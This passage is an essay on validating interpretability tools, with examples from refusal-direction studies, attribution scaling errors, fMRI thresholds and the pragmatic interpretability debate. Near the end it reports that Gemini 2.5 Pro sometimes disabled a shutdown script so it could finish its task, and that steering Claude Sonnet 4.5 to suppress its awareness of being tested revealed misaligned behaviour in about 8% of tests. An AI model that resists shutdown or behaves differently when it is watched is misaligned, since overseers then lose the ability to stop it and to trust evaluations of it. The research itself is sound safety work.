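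Citations can also spread an error. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)*, published in 2024, found 152 papers that cited one simulation study to justify their threshold. Only 30 used the thresholds the study recommended, and none used both the voxel size and the amount of smoothing its simulation assumed, so the study did not cover their cases.

### A plausible number instead of an error

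When an fMRI package's assumptions failed, it output a cluster and a *p*-value without warning, just as it would have for a real effect. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes six cases, published in September, in which interpretability tools failed in much the same way. The cases come from research into how language models refuse requests and represent moral questions.

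In one case, Reblitz-Richardson examined whether refusal depends on a model's representation of morality, using one direction in the activations that separates refused requests from accepted ones and three that represent moral content. The tool measures how much of the refusal direction lies in the space spanned by those three, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). A low score would suggest that refusal is separate from morality.

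The positive control left out each known moral direction in turn and measured it against the others. In the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, these directions scored 0.40 to 0.47. The baseline was a set of random directions with the same statistical spread as the model's activations, and 5% of them scored above 0.557. Because the tool could not distinguish known moral directions from random ones, a low score for refusal would have been uninformative.

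The tool failed because of where in the text Reblitz-Richardson took the measurement. At the marker just before the model's reply, where it settles on refusing or complying, the activations vary in only about 15 effective dimensions, although the model has thousands. A typical random direction in such a narrow space lies partly within any three directions, by about

√(3 / 14.7) ≈ 0.45

In a space of 4,000 dimensions, the same calculation gives 0.03, so a score of 0.45 would be striking there. Reblitz-Richardson therefore proposes running the positive control at every position and discarding any position where it does not beat the baseline. Researchers should also report the effective number of dimensions, though relying on that number alone can be misleading. In GPT-OSS-20B, doing so would have ruled out a position where the moral directions scored 0.53 against a baseline of 0.48.

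Reblitz-Richardson replaces the failed test with the cosine between the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgement, where 0 means perpendicular. In OLMo the cosine was about 0.10, while 5% of random cosines exceeded 0.41. Reblitz-Richardson interprets this as active separation, which is too strong. If the random cosines follow a bell curve, more than a third of them would be at least as close to zero, so this result doesn't prove much either.

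The other case concerns attribution, which divides a change in the residual stream among the parts of the network that produced it. Since the stream is a sum of what those parts write, their contributions along the refusal direction should add up to the total in the stream. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the attributed contributions added up to 3.05 times that total.

Models such as Llama and Qwen add each block's output to the residual stream unchanged. OLMo-3 rescales it first, and the attribution method had skipped this step. Multiplying each contribution by the correct scaling factor brought the ratio to 0.9999 and raised the share of the refusal direction attributed to the MLPs from 0.23 to 0.38.

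The existing check on this ratio only required it to be at least 0.90, so 3.05 passed. Whoever set that minimum had expected the method to miss contributions, not to add false ones. Reblitz-Richardson now requires a ratio between 0.90 and 1.10.

The table lists the other four cases.

| Apparent finding | What was wrong | Models |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension with 32% of the variance spoils every reading in Llama | The outlier affects positions in the request, but not the position where the model decides | Llama, OLMo |
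| No direction stands out from random ones | One dimension holds 59% of the variance in Qwen, so nearly all the random directions point along it | Qwen, Llama |
| Text added to its reasoning can push GPT-OSS towards refusing but not away from it | The harmful requests were already refused almost every time. Stronger text later changed 6 of 10 | GPT-OSS |
| Llama commits to refusal in one direction and OLMo does not | The measurement came after Llama had decided. Four layers earlier, the difference fell from 1.03 to 0.26 | Llama, OLMo |

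Reblitz-Richardson recommends four habits to catch such errors. Researchers should compare each reading with positive controls and random baselines. If an intervention has erratic effects, they should check whether it changes another outcome that it should change. They should work out beforehand the smallest effect the experiment could detect. They should also state which layer they measured and where it sits relative to the layer where the model makes its decision.

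The evidence for these habits comes from a single research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two of its four models. Reblitz-Richardson also admits that the list could include only failures that someone caught. The checks did not catch one in the author's own earlier paper, which reported that a model's late layers are 7 to 15 times as fragile as its early ones. Most of that difference came from late layers having larger activations, and after a correction for size the ratio was about 2. A fresh re-reading found the mistake after publication, although earlier working sessions had gone over the result many times.

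### Claims that outrun their methods

A tool can also work correctly while people claim too much for it. Shruti Joshi, Aaron Mueller and colleagues examine this problem in their February 2026 paper *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of question. The lowest is whether two things go together, the next is whether changing one changes the other, and the highest is what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung doesn't support a claim on a higher one.

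A probe that predicts refusal, for example, is on the lowest rung, so it cannot show that the model uses what the probe reads. If changing the activations makes the model refuse more often, we can claim that effect for the prompts tested, but not that we have found the mechanism of refusal or that the change will work against new jailbreaks. The table gives three of their comparisons.

| Method | Common claim | What the evidence supports |
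|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | The features are the model's own set of concepts | The features reconstruct the activations sparsely; another set might do as well |
| Automatic labels | The feature stands for the concept in its label | The label predicts when the feature is active in new text |
| Circuit discovery | The circuit is what produces the behaviour | Disabling the circuit changes the behaviour on the tested prompts |

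Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which quantity they are estimating, which interventions they allow, and which other explanations would fit the same evidence. This resembles Lin and Liu's call for numbered assumptions, but it is more useful for choosing a method because it starts from the claim someone wants to make.

Reblitz-Richardson's programme had a mismatch of this kind. Steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a direction for harmfulness reversed 23% of its decisions to refuse or comply, which looked like evidence that the direction controls refusal. In a later control with steering vectors of equal length, the harmfulness direction reversed no decisions, while random directions reversed many. The number of reversals is therefore weak evidence about any particular direction, at least at those strengths.

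### Toolkits, defaults and AI agents

Shared software spreads both errors and corrections. FSL's users inherited a threshold that few of them would have chosen, and GingerALE's users inherited a correction. The libraries and replacement models that people share for circuit tracing can spread errors in the same way. A method can also fail on a new model when its code hasn't changed. Attribution that adds up correctly in Llama overshoots threefold in OLMo-3, and someone who has only used it on Llama has no reason to expect that.

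AI agents could make this worse because they call tools so often. AuditBench alone involved 896 runs with each set of tools. Repeated calls help when errors are random, because random errors tend to cancel out, but not when every call has the same fault. If an agent ran the projection test on 500 directions at OLMo's decision position, it could get 500 unremarkable scores, and their consistency would look like strong evidence that moral content plays no part there.

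A person or an agent might become suspicious after the tenth such result, but it would be unwise to count on that. Reblitz-Richardson used Claude agents extensively to write the experimental scripts, and the errors still got into the results. We can't tell from this whether people working alone would have made fewer errors.

Agents also make controls easy to run. A toolkit could run a positive control with each call and return an error instead of a score when the control fails. Reblitz-Richardson's code already detects models that rescale their outputs and applies the correction automatically. A tool that sometimes returns an error would give users fewer results, which may be why few developers build one. Auditors could also learn from fMRI's missing data by keeping the activations and exact model version behind each reading, so that someone who later finds a fault can redo the analysis.

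### The case for using tools early

People have often made good use of instruments they did not understand. Biologists had used microscopes for about two centuries before Abbe's work on diffraction, and if they had waited for a correct theory, they would have missed the discovery of cells. Use can also improve an instrument, as it did with thermometers. On this view, requiring full validation before use would deprive researchers of the experience they need to validate a tool.

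Google DeepMind's interpretability team has made the strongest version of this argument for AI. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. Its researchers now choose a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, then a proxy task on today's models that gives them measurable feedback on their progress towards it. Success on a good proxy should make them more confident that they are closer to the goal. They try the simplest methods first, such as prompting or reading the model's written reasoning, and use more elaborate tools only if these fail.

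Nanda draws the lesson partly from the team's work on sparse autoencoders. In 2024 the team spent months improving how well the autoencoders reconstructed activations, but nobody could say how much error was acceptable, or for what purpose. The team learned much more from practical tests, in which the autoencoders mostly did worse than simple probes.

The pragmatic programme's best example is Anthropic's steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its awareness of being tested. The existing tests had found no misaligned behaviour, but with steering the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers didn't need a complete theory of what the steering direction represents to learn that the original result was misleading.

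In another example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Google DeepMind's researchers were able to investigate this without a tool that reads activations. They read the model's reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied.

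### When the proxy drifts from the goal

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical essay, argues that understanding a model and improving a score are separate aims, and that researchers who pursue both will end up putting the score first. Its example is the natural language autoencoder, which it says fails at both. The autoencoder's sentences can be false, and nobody can trace which part of an activation led to them. The essay concludes that researchers should commit to one aim.

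Brain imaging supports part of this criticism. The earliest fMRI experiments used simple movements, and if detecting the brain's response to finger-tapping had been a proxy task, all three packages would probably have passed, because the response is strong enough to find even with a loose threshold. The fault appeared only in scans of people who were doing nothing. A proxy task made up entirely of positive cases can't reveal false alarms, and improving a tool on such a task may increase them.

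Nanda acknowledges that a proxy can diverge from the goal it stands for. His example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, which would do very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. He recommends that teams regularly look for ways this could happen and change the proxy when it does. He is also cautious about model organisms and networks as small as GPT-2 Small, because their quirks may not generalize. Critics could fairly answer that a team under pressure will be slow to abandon a proxy while its score is rising.

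Understanding needs a test too, which is the reply to the essay's either-or. Reconstruction error was a proxy for understanding, and it turned out to be a poor one. In the blind auditing game, a team scored well only if it could explain why the model behaved oddly, so it was hard to score well without understanding. Another objection is that great discoveries rarely come from work chosen for its measurable use. Nanda concedes this might be true and thinks some researchers should continue with basic science, but expects too many to prefer it.

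Joshi and colleagues do not reject the pragmatic approach, and they think causal reasoning can help predict when success on a proxy will carry over to the goal. This matters for the steering experiment on Sonnet 4.5. Random directions can also change a model's answers, so a rise to 8% is evidence about test awareness only if unrelated directions of the same length do not produce it. The proxy argument does not remove the need for this control.

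The comparison with microscopes works best where users can check a reading in some other way. Biologists can intervene on the cell, and Anthropic's researchers could read the steered model's output. Someone looking at a map of brain activity, or at a monitor that has raised no alarm, usually has no comparable check.
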